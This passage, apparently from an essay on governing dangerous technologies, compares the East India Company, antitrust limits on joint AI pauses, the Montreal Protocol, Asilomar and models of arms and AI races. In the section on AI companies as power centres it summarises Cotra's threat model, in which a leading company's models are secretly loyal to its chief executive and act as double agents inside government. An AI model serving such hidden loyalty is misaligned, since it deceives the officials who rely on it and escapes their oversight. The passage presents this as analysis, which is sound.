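| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
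| 1833 | Ended its remaining monopoly, of tea and the China trade, and made it stop trading |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 |

Parliament could do this because the company depended on it for loans and for the renewal of its charter every twenty years or so. The directors also lived in London, within reach of the courts. Even so, 85 years passed between the first of these acts and the last, and in that time the company conquered much of India.

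A bolder bill of 1783 would have given control of the company to commissioners whom Parliament named. Its opponents warned that whoever chose the company's officials would gain enormous patronage. They had a point, since a politician who takes over a company that is too powerful may become too powerful as well. The House of Lords rejected the bill after King George III let it be known that he would regard its supporters as enemies. The act of 1858 settled the contest between the company and the British state, but it left Indians under a new ruler they still could not remove.

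### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies can also abuse their power together, and antitrust law is strictest about agreements between competitors. The Washington Naval Treaty halted building and fixed each country's share of tonnage. If five shipbuilding companies had signed the same agreement, they would have formed a textbook cartel.

A safety agreement is hard to tell from a cartel by its effects. Suppose four AI companies are each about to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to win customers from one another. If all four wait a year, each can put off the spending and keep its customers, whether they are waiting to test the new models for dangers or to keep profiting from the old ones.

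*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American courts might treat a joint pause. The courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example.

The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. If each company decides on its own to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with an auditor, who would test their models and tell them when to stop. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend than a formal agreement among them, but still risky. The commitments, monitoring and penalties that would keep companies to a pause are also evidence that an agreement exists.

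Safety may not be an acceptable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient when the danger is a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and, if the company loses, triple damages.

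Unlike states, companies have an authority above them. If Congress required AI developers to stop at some level of danger, most of the problem would disappear, because companies that stopped to obey the law would not be conspiring with each other.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

AI companies faced this problem in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary.

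On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

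Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did, and called some forms of the second "legally challenging". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down. They also cite the July statement's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally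 slow" development.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and much of their evidence is that rivals publicly welcomed the same essay on the same day. A company can welcome a proposal without promising to carry it out. The suit may still discourage the companies from making a promise firm enough for the others to rely on.

Amodei had expected legal trouble. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government would not have to attend these conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption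 to defense bill*.

The Trump administration was suspicious of the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption and called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies were seeking a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei's essay had requested. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

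Anthropic's self-interest is a reasonable concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown would tend to preserve its lead, and Amodei's essay promises more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei's worry may be sincere, but the leading company should not set the terms of a slowdown.

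In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether joint restraint on AI needs special protection from antitrust law. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven anonymous answers. Only one expert seemed open to an exemption. Most opposed one but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, for example in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a company's plan. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a law. A third said AI developers had shown they could not be trusted to protect the public, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance.

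The seven selected answers favor guidance, though they are not a survey. The Justice Department can tell a company by letter what the department will do, but the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs brought the September suit. A statute could protect the companies from all three. In November, Amodei proposed principles for such a statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

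### Are AI companies power centres?

The leading AI companies are close to being centres of power, because they need almost no one's permission to build their technology. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares the $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with the more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. These companies therefore depend less on government money than the East India Company did in 1772.

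Anthropic's attempt to block some uses of its technology had mixed results. In late 2025 and early 2026, it was in a dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), which wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a "supply chain risk", even though, as Segal notes, the military was using its model Claude in operations in Iran. Anthropic went to court, where a judge called the department's conduct troubling. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department.

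*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) calls the dispute a warning shot, and both sides of it are worrying. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide how an army may fight. But officers and suppliers who can refuse to cooperate are among the last obstacles to a government that turns on its own citizens, and the department tried to make refusal ruinous. Competition favoured the department because it was, in Galbraith's terms, a large buyer with other sellers to turn to. Its bargaining position would have been much weaker if no other company's model had been nearly as good.

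In June 2026 the government also showed that it could stop a company from selling its technology. It took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Officials wanted Anthropic to fix a flaw that allowed people to bypass one model's safeguards. This suggests that AI companies are centres of power only while their government allows it.

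The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks this could change quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues as follows:

1. Governments will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, for example to find flaws in software before attackers do.
2. For the past couple of years, the leading companies have been within a few months of one another.
3. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months will mean a much larger difference in ability.
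4. Only the leader's own AI might then be good enough to defend against the leader's AI.
5. The police and the army would have to rely on that company. If its models were secretly loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

To illustrate the third step, suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months. A company three months ahead is then about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. If the measure doubles every two weeks instead, the same lead makes the company about 90 times as capable.

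It is less certain that ability would lead to power. An AI company needs chips, electricity and data centres, most of which its government can reach much more easily than Parliament could reach eighteenth-century Bengal. A government that saw the danger could do permanently what it did for twenty days in June. One reader of Cotra's essay thought that governments were more likely to take over the companies, partly or completely. That would give the companies' power to the executive, much as opponents of the 1783 bill feared. But a government can intervene only if it knows what the company has, and a company that keeps its best model to itself may not tell the government.

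Cotra doubts that governments could keep several companies level with one another, and she thinks a close race would leave less time to make AI safe. Instead, she would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would check that they did both.

The first of these rules resembles the AT&T decree and could fail in a similar way. Bell's rivals gained little from its telephone patents while Bell still controlled the network. A government that could buy the leading company's best model, but run it only in that company's data centres, would still depend on the company. Selling every model to anyone would also give many more people access to dangerous abilities.

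The companies' latest promises to the American government are much weaker than Cotra's rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen's critical account, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), the document encourages companies to use internal controls while training models, to appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's computers, and to hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this meant each company's own board. No public authority would see the reports or be able to punish a company for ignoring them. The Speaker of the House of Representatives spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be.

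Relying on a shareholder-controlled board to check its own company is roughly what Britain did with the East India Company before 1773. Parliament intervened that year because the company needed a loan. The American government showed in June that it had the power to act, but in September it chose to rely on the companies' assurances.

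## Overlapping authorities with no single head

Scholars use the term polycentric governance for rule-making by many partly independent authorities whose jurisdictions overlap and none of which is in charge of the rest. The authorities can be public or private and can work at any level from a village to the world. A company overseen only by its own board can ignore an unwelcome audit, but it would have more trouble ignoring a national regulator, a city council, a research funder and a foreign government that each controlled something it needed.

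### Polycentric or merely fragmented

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues applied the idea to city government in 1961, when critics were complaining that American cities had too many small authorities. Elinor Ostrom, his wife, spent decades testing it and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) repeats the 1961 definition, "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". These centres form a system only to the extent that they take account of one another, by competing, making contracts, cooperating or taking their conflicts to someone who can settle them.

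Suppose country A's safety board requires every test missile to carry an explosive charge so that engineers can destroy it if it strays, while the joint airspace commission forbids explosives above shipping lanes. If the two bodies never talk, engineers testing missiles over those lanes cannot obey both and will probably obey whichever inspects more often. If the bodies have a joint panel, they can agree to move the flights away from the ships. The authorities overlap in both cases, but without a panel to reconcile their rules, the system is only fragmented.

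Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, adds that authorities need ways to learn from one another and hold one another accountable. He studied a reef fishery in Palau that had moved from community control to a polycentric system. The new system lacked some of these features, which partly explained why it did not deliver all the benefits scholars expect.

Elinor Ostrom's teams studied police departments to test the critics' complaint. They never found a large department that served its neighbourhoods better than smaller departments served similar ones nearby. In 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. But the best number of authorities depended on the task, and for crime laboratories and radio systems, areas with only a few providers did better.

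### How users govern a shared resource

Ostrom is best known for her work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. People are hard to exclude from these resources, and whatever one person takes is lost to the others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users would inevitably ruin a shared resource unless the state took control of it or divided it into private property.

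*Revisiting the Commons*, by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, collected evidence against Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons". In Nepal, researchers compared how intensively people farmed land served by 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems and 21 government-owned ones. On their measure, 100 per cent meant that all the land was farmed for one full season. Near the water source, intensity was 246 per cent in the farmers' systems and 208 per cent in the government's. At the far end of the canals, where water runs short first, it was 237 per cent in the farmers' systems and 182 per cent in the government's.

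The government's systems had dams of concrete and steel, while the farmers used mud, stones and trees. A likely reason the farmers' systems did better is that mud dams need constant repair. Farmers near the source need the labour of those at the far end, so they have to leave some water for them. With a concrete dam, they don't need that labour and have less reason to share. The government may also have built where farming was harder, although its systems still did worse after researchers allowed for slope, size and other sources of water.

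Laboratory experiments help to explain how such bargains form. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. A group of selfish players was predicted to put in 64. Groups that could not talk put in even more, so Hardin's prediction was roughly right for strangers in that position. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines earned 90 per cent of the best possible return.

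In 1990 Ostrom listed eight principles that long-lasting systems tended to share. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) asked how well these principles would work for global resources and for the risks of new technologies.

| Principle | Among farmers who share a canal | Difficulty at global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may take water | Everyone uses the atmosphere |
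| Rules that fit local conditions | Water shares follow the seasons | Conditions vary enormously, and no world authority can enforce the rules |
| Users help to make the rules | Farmers vote at a meeting | Billions of people have a stake, and the winners and losers are different people |
| Monitors answer to the users | Farmers pay a guard | The biggest users hold the data and have reason to under-report |
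| Penalties start small and rise | A first theft brings a small fine | Offenders and victims live in different countries, or even different centuries |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Neighbours meet the same day | The parties share no political system |
| Governments let users make rules | The state recognises the farmers' association | Local users may push their costs onto outsiders |
| Layers of organisation | Each branch canal has its own committee | Lower layers may lack money and expertise |

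Stern thought that every principle except the one about boundaries could still apply in some form, and added others, such as investing in science and planning for rules to change.

Ostrom's principles have good support for local resources. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies and recorded which principles were present in 77 cases and whether each community had managed its resource well. For every principle, at least twice as many cases fitted Ostrom's account as contradicted it. These are correlations, and a community that already gets on well may find it easier both to hire a guard and to protect its forest. Cox and colleagues also worked at Ostrom's university and drew partly on its library, though they coded cases by the original researchers' judgements rather than their own.

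### From the village to the planet

In 2010 Ostrom extended the argument to climate change:

1. An enforceable treaty will take a long time, and waiting for one is dangerous.
2. The usual theory predicts that nobody will cut emissions without an outside authority, but many groups have restrained themselves without one.
3. Many cuts also bring local benefits. A family that insulates its house, for example, saves on heating.
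4. When many authorities try different policies, they can compare the results and copy what works.
5. Governments should therefore encourage action at every level while they negotiate a treaty.

By then the mayors of more than 1,000 American cities had promised to cut emissions, and ten states were auctioning permits to emit. Ostrom conceded that such efforts had not yet greatly reduced emissions worldwide.

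Her third premise is weak for many dangerous technologies. A state that gives up a missile may save money, but it also loses power over its neighbours.

The fourth premise requires that people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. Ostrom and colleagues observed that separate local experiments greatly reduce the chance of disaster across a whole region. If ten fisheries each have an independent 20 per cent chance of collapse, the chance that all ten collapse is about one in ten million. But if ten countries each have the same independent chance of releasing a disease that spreads everywhere, the chance of at least one release is 89 per cent. Variety protects people when failures stay local, but it can endanger them when one failure harms everyone. Ostrom and colleagues gave a related warning about global resources: "we have only one globe with which to experiment".

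### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the most encouraging global case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. At later meetings, member countries agreed to ban CFCs, from 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones.

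The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members were barred from buying CFCs from them and, a few years later, from selling them CFCs or importing their CFC refrigerators. Suppose a country that stays out gains 10 points from continuing to use CFCs but loses up to 20, in proportion to members' share of its trade. It should join once members account for more than half its trade. The protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. If those countries also accounted for about two-thirds of this country's trade, it would have lost about 13 points by staying out from the start. Each new member then increased the losses for countries still outside. In a supplier club, by contrast, a seller that stays out can profit from the others' restraint.

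Developing countries had caused little of the damage and did not want to pay to repair it. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, for example when a refrigerator factory needed new machinery. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on its committee, which has approved more than $4 billion. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Chemical companies came to support limits on CFCs as substitutes became likely. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted new limits for years. It accepted the idea of international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. A ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes that DuPont was well placed to supply. But the substitutes were not ready when the treaty was signed in 1987, and companies invested in them largely because they expected limits.

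The protocol also provides for regular reports from panels of scientists and industry engineers on the ozone layer and on which uses of the chemicals have alternatives. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, and the new limits bind all members. This avoids a problem that Ostrom and colleagues identified in most global agreements, where each government must consent and can hold out for special privileges.

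Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have ended about 99 per cent of their production and use of the ozone-destroying chemicals it lists. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 independent scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, a violation that official reports had missed. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

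Conditions for solving the ozone problem were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the CFCs, the chemicals gave no country the means to conquer another, and the American government estimated that a ban would be worth its cost to the United States even if no other country acted.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the bacterium might escape, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

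About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with precautions that increased with the risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would still put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules for the work it paid for. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

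Nobody is known to have broken the pause. It lasted only seven months and covered only some experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another, depended on the same funders and wanted to publish in the same journals. They also had reason to fear harsher rules from politicians if they did nothing. No company was yet selling a product made this way. In these respects the biologists resembled Nepalese farmers more than states in an arms race.

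The NIH rules did not bind companies that used their own money, though many followed them voluntarily. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, applied the rules to every laboratory within its limits, public or private. No American authority could bind the Soviet government. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar soon after their government created Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of its secret weapons programme.

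Most recombinant DNA work turned out to be less dangerous than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The pause is good evidence that a small profession can stop work for a few months, but it probably did not prevent a disaster.

### Gaps, duplication and lenient authorities

Someone who faces several authorities may look for the most lenient one. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat a blood disease by inserting genes into patients' cells. He treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy without the approval of his university's review board. The US National Institutes of Health could still punish him for work done abroad because he needed its money, and it later withdrew some of his funding.

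Companies can do something similar by moving a factory. Ostrom calls this leakage and lists it among the dangers of her own approach, along with inconsistent rules, unqualified inspectors, free riding and gaming. Her example of gaming involves HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas formed when making a refrigerant. Under a United Nations climate scheme, factories could earn credits for destroying the gas. These credits made up almost 30 per cent of the scheme's market, and a factory could earn nearly twice as much from them as from the refrigerant. Some factories appear to have made the gas mainly to destroy it. The refrigerant, a substitute for CFCs, also damages ozone, so the climate scheme was rewarding production that the Montreal Protocol's members were trying to end. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

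Power can be unevenly spread even where there are many authorities. Morrison, Adger and colleagues argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that scholars tend to study the formal structure and neglect who can influence it. Under the European Union's water law, for example, local officials close to farming interests used their discretion to weaken the standards. Outsiders may also find it hard to see which of the many bodies is responsible. Morrison and colleagues add that power can also help, such as when new coalitions and monitoring groups make the stronger parties more accountable.

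### AI rules in late 2026

AI developers face a patchwork of authorities with very different powers.

| Authority | Main rules | If a developer ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act of 2024: makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| US federal government | Executive orders, export controls and voluntary commitments | Varies; in June 2026 it took one company's best models off the market for twenty days |
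| California | Law in force since January 2026: large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| China | Rules of 2023: many public AI services need a security assessment and must register | Regulators can suspend the service |
| United Nations | A 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments, both created in 2025 | No penalty |

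Some of these authorities take account of one another. California's law allows the state to accept a federal standard for incident reports if it is at least as strict as the state's own. The European rules apply to any model on the European market, wherever its developer trained it, so a company that wants European customers cannot avoid them by moving abroad. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures work in a somewhat similar way.

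Overlapping authorities also duplicate each other's requirements. California generally gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident. A New York law due to take effect in January 2027 gives them 72 hours, and the European Union has its own deadlines. Reporting one accident three times is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies need a single national standard. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws.

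Merging the rules would reduce this burden and leave fewer lenient authorities to choose from, but it would also remove independent checks. Suppose three regulators examine a model independently and any of them can stop its release. If each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all three miss it is about 3 per cent. But if each wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe models, together they block about 27 per cent. If all three rely on the developer's own tests, the benefit disappears, but the developer still has to deal with three offices.

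The police studies suggest a compromise in which authorities share incident forms and testing laboratories, as small police departments share crime laboratories, but decide separately whether to act. A single national standard makes more sense if it is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. If Congress replaced those laws with only voluntary promises, developers would have less paperwork, but almost no authority would be able to stop them.

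Merging these rules would still leave out military AI. The European act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and the United Nations panel and dialogue cover only non-military uses. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, predicts that this division will last, with companies and regulators cooperating on commercial systems while governments develop their own in secret. Max bases this on an analogy with trade between Russia and the European Union, which continued for years while their security relations got worse. If the prediction is right, the authorities best placed to learn from one another will have little influence over military systems.

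## Races that speed development and weaken precautions

When no common authority restrains the developers of a technology, each may try to get it first. Such a race can speed up development and tempt developers to spend less time on safety. The two effects need separate evidence, because people can work fast without becoming careless.

### Racing from fear and racing for a prize

In a security dilemma, country B from the earlier example would like best that nobody had the missile, and builds one only because it doubts its neighbours. A country racing for a prize would like best to be the only one that has it. Suppose B now gives 4 points to having the missile alone, 3 to nobody having it, 2 to everyone having it and 1 to going without while others build. If p is again the chance that both neighbours abstain, then

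- building is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) to B, and
- abstaining is worth 3p + 1(1 − p).

Building scores exactly one point more than not building, whatever the value of p. Proof of the neighbours' good intentions would make no difference here, although it could end an arms build-up driven by fear. Fixed ratios like those of the Washington Naval Treaty, which let each navy keep its rank with fewer ships, would not help either, because a race has only one first place. To stop the race, someone has to shrink the prize, share it or punish those who compete for it.

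A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a competitor would continue if it learned that its rivals had stopped. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by then its leaders also wanted the bomb for the war against Japan and for the influence it might give them over the Soviet Union.

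### Europe's gunpowder tournament

The economic historian Philip Hoffman has used the idea of a prize to explain why Western Europe improved gunpowder weapons faster than anyone else. In his model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize P, such as territory, trade or glory. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and the taxes to support it, then buys military resources z at a price of c per unit. His chance of winning equals his share of the resources both sides have bought. The first ruler can therefore expect

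P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b.

If each ruler makes his best choice given what the other does, the first ruler's expected gain from fighting is P × c₂²/(c₁ + c₂)² − b, where P is the value of the prize, b is the fixed cost of fighting, and c₁ and c₂ are the first and second rulers' costs per unit. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, the fixed cost is 10 and both rulers pay 1 per unit. Each buys 25 units and expects to gain 15 points, so they fight. If the second ruler has to pay 3 per unit, he would expect to lose about 4 points by fighting, so he doesn't fight, which leaves the first ruler with no opponent and little reason to buy anything.

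Spending matters in Hoffman's model because armies learn by using weapons. Each unit of resources spent gives them another chance to stumble on an improvement, and rivals then copy what works. The model predicts rapid progress where rulers fight often, raise money cheaply, are evenly matched, rely on gunpowder and can learn from their enemies. Western Europe met all these conditions for centuries, while China spent much of its effort fighting nomadic horsemen, against whom early guns were less useful. European kings also had little reason to hold back, because they enjoyed most of the glory while their subjects bore most of the costs.

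Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, measured the progress by comparing the prices of weapons with the cost of the labour and materials that went into them. He estimates that productivity in making French artillery grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 1463 to 1785, enough to multiply output from the same inputs by almost seven. The 0.1 per cent typical of large industries before the industrial revolution would have raised it by less than 40 per cent over the same period. French infantry also improved, from about one successful shot per man every five minutes around 1600 to two a minute by 1750, because flintlock muskets misfired less often and were quicker to load, and bayonets had made pikemen unnecessary.

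Some of these estimates rest on very few prices, only seven for English muskets. English and French prices also cannot show that other regions improved more slowly, so Hoffman supports that claim partly with the movement of weapons and experts. Asian rulers hired European gunfounders, and after a naval battle in 1571 Venetian founders judged captured Ottoman cannon fit only for melting down.

*Myths of military revolution* raises a more basic objection about what the better weapons achieved. It argues that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas did not use the tactics and large armies of European warfare, and that before industrialisation Europeans expanded mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful local rulers. If so, the tournament explains much less about European conquest than Hoffman believes, though it could still explain why the guns got better.

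### What happened to guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's warring lords also competed in a military tournament, which eventually ended. They adopted the matchlock musket soon after Portuguese travellers brought it in 1543. One northern lord, Date of Sendai, took 100 gunners to the invasion of Korea in 1592 and fielded 1,200 in 1600. That year Tokugawa Ieyasu won the battle that made him master of Japan. In 1607 his government restricted authorised gunmaking to the town of Nagahama and required gunsmiths there to get its approval for sales. Production continued elsewhere but later collapsed. The city of Sakai made roughly 2,500 guns or more a year in the 1650s and 1660s, but at most about 500 a year by 1700.

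Japanese historians reject the American writer Noel Perrin's famous 1979 account of this decline, in which Japan gave up the gun and went back to the sword, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun*. Perrin's story had encouraged readers who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. But the authorities mainly wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else and to prevent private violence, and farmers kept guns to protect their crops. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, farmers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, likewise finds that guns became farm tools and marks of rank. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, even during protests.

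Japan did not abolish firearms, so it is not a precedent for abolishing nuclear weapons. The part of the story that Hoffman's model relies on is better supported. Once no lord could hope to defeat the Tokugawa, the armies stopped fighting and had few chances to learn. Most guns in circulation were old, and matchlocks remained the normal type long after European armies had replaced them.

The comparison between Japan and Europe is still not a controlled experiment. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, uses the two cases to test whether guns caused the military changes of the sixteenth century, and gives more weight to the growth of strong governments. On that view, the same political change that ended Japan's wars would have altered its armies with or without guns. The Tokugawa also kept control by other means, including holding the lords' families in the capital as hostages. But they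 had no authority over foreign powers. When American steam warships arrived in 1853, Japan had nothing to match them and soon had to accept treaties on foreign terms.

### The precipice model

Competition makes Hoffman's rulers spend more, but their weapons mainly endanger their enemies and their own soldiers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. The paper is about AI, but its model applies to any race that gives the winner a large advantage.

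Each of n teams has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

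Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That would be worth at most s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's safety level. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, and the leader can choose

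s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 0.8 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

The most capable team always wins this race, and it would also win if every team were careful. It takes risks only because the runner-up would otherwise overtake it. When its lead is small, it has to give up nearly all its precautions.

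Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. The next table applies their formulas to teams with the greatest enmity the model allows (e = 1). A larger μ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
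| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal (the middle row). In that case a team takes risks if it is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

More surprisingly, ignorance of everyone's capability, including one's own, is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to skimp on precautions, while a team that knows nothing might be far ahead or hopelessly behind, and in either case skimping would gain it nothing. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and skill matters little, but it can be more dangerous in other conditions.

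### Testing the assumptions

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster harms everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the danger instead falls on the team that cuts corners. Careless teams work faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback. If a careless team would win a race 80 per cent of the time but has an even chance of ruining its project, it wins only 40 per cent of the time, and its careful rival does better. This assumption suits a manufacturer whose product may explode in its own factory, but not a laboratory whose virus may escape.

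Another assumption is that the teams cannot stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing, at a safety level of 0.85, and a moratorium. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. To simplify, suppose the countries are equally capable, and a country that races while the other pauses is sure to win. If its rival pauses, a country gets 0.85 by racing and 1 − W/2 by pausing too, so it should pause if W is below 0.3. If its rival races, it should race. A small enough advantage therefore turns the race back into a stag hunt, in which trust matters again. With a larger advantage, each country would race even if its rival paused.

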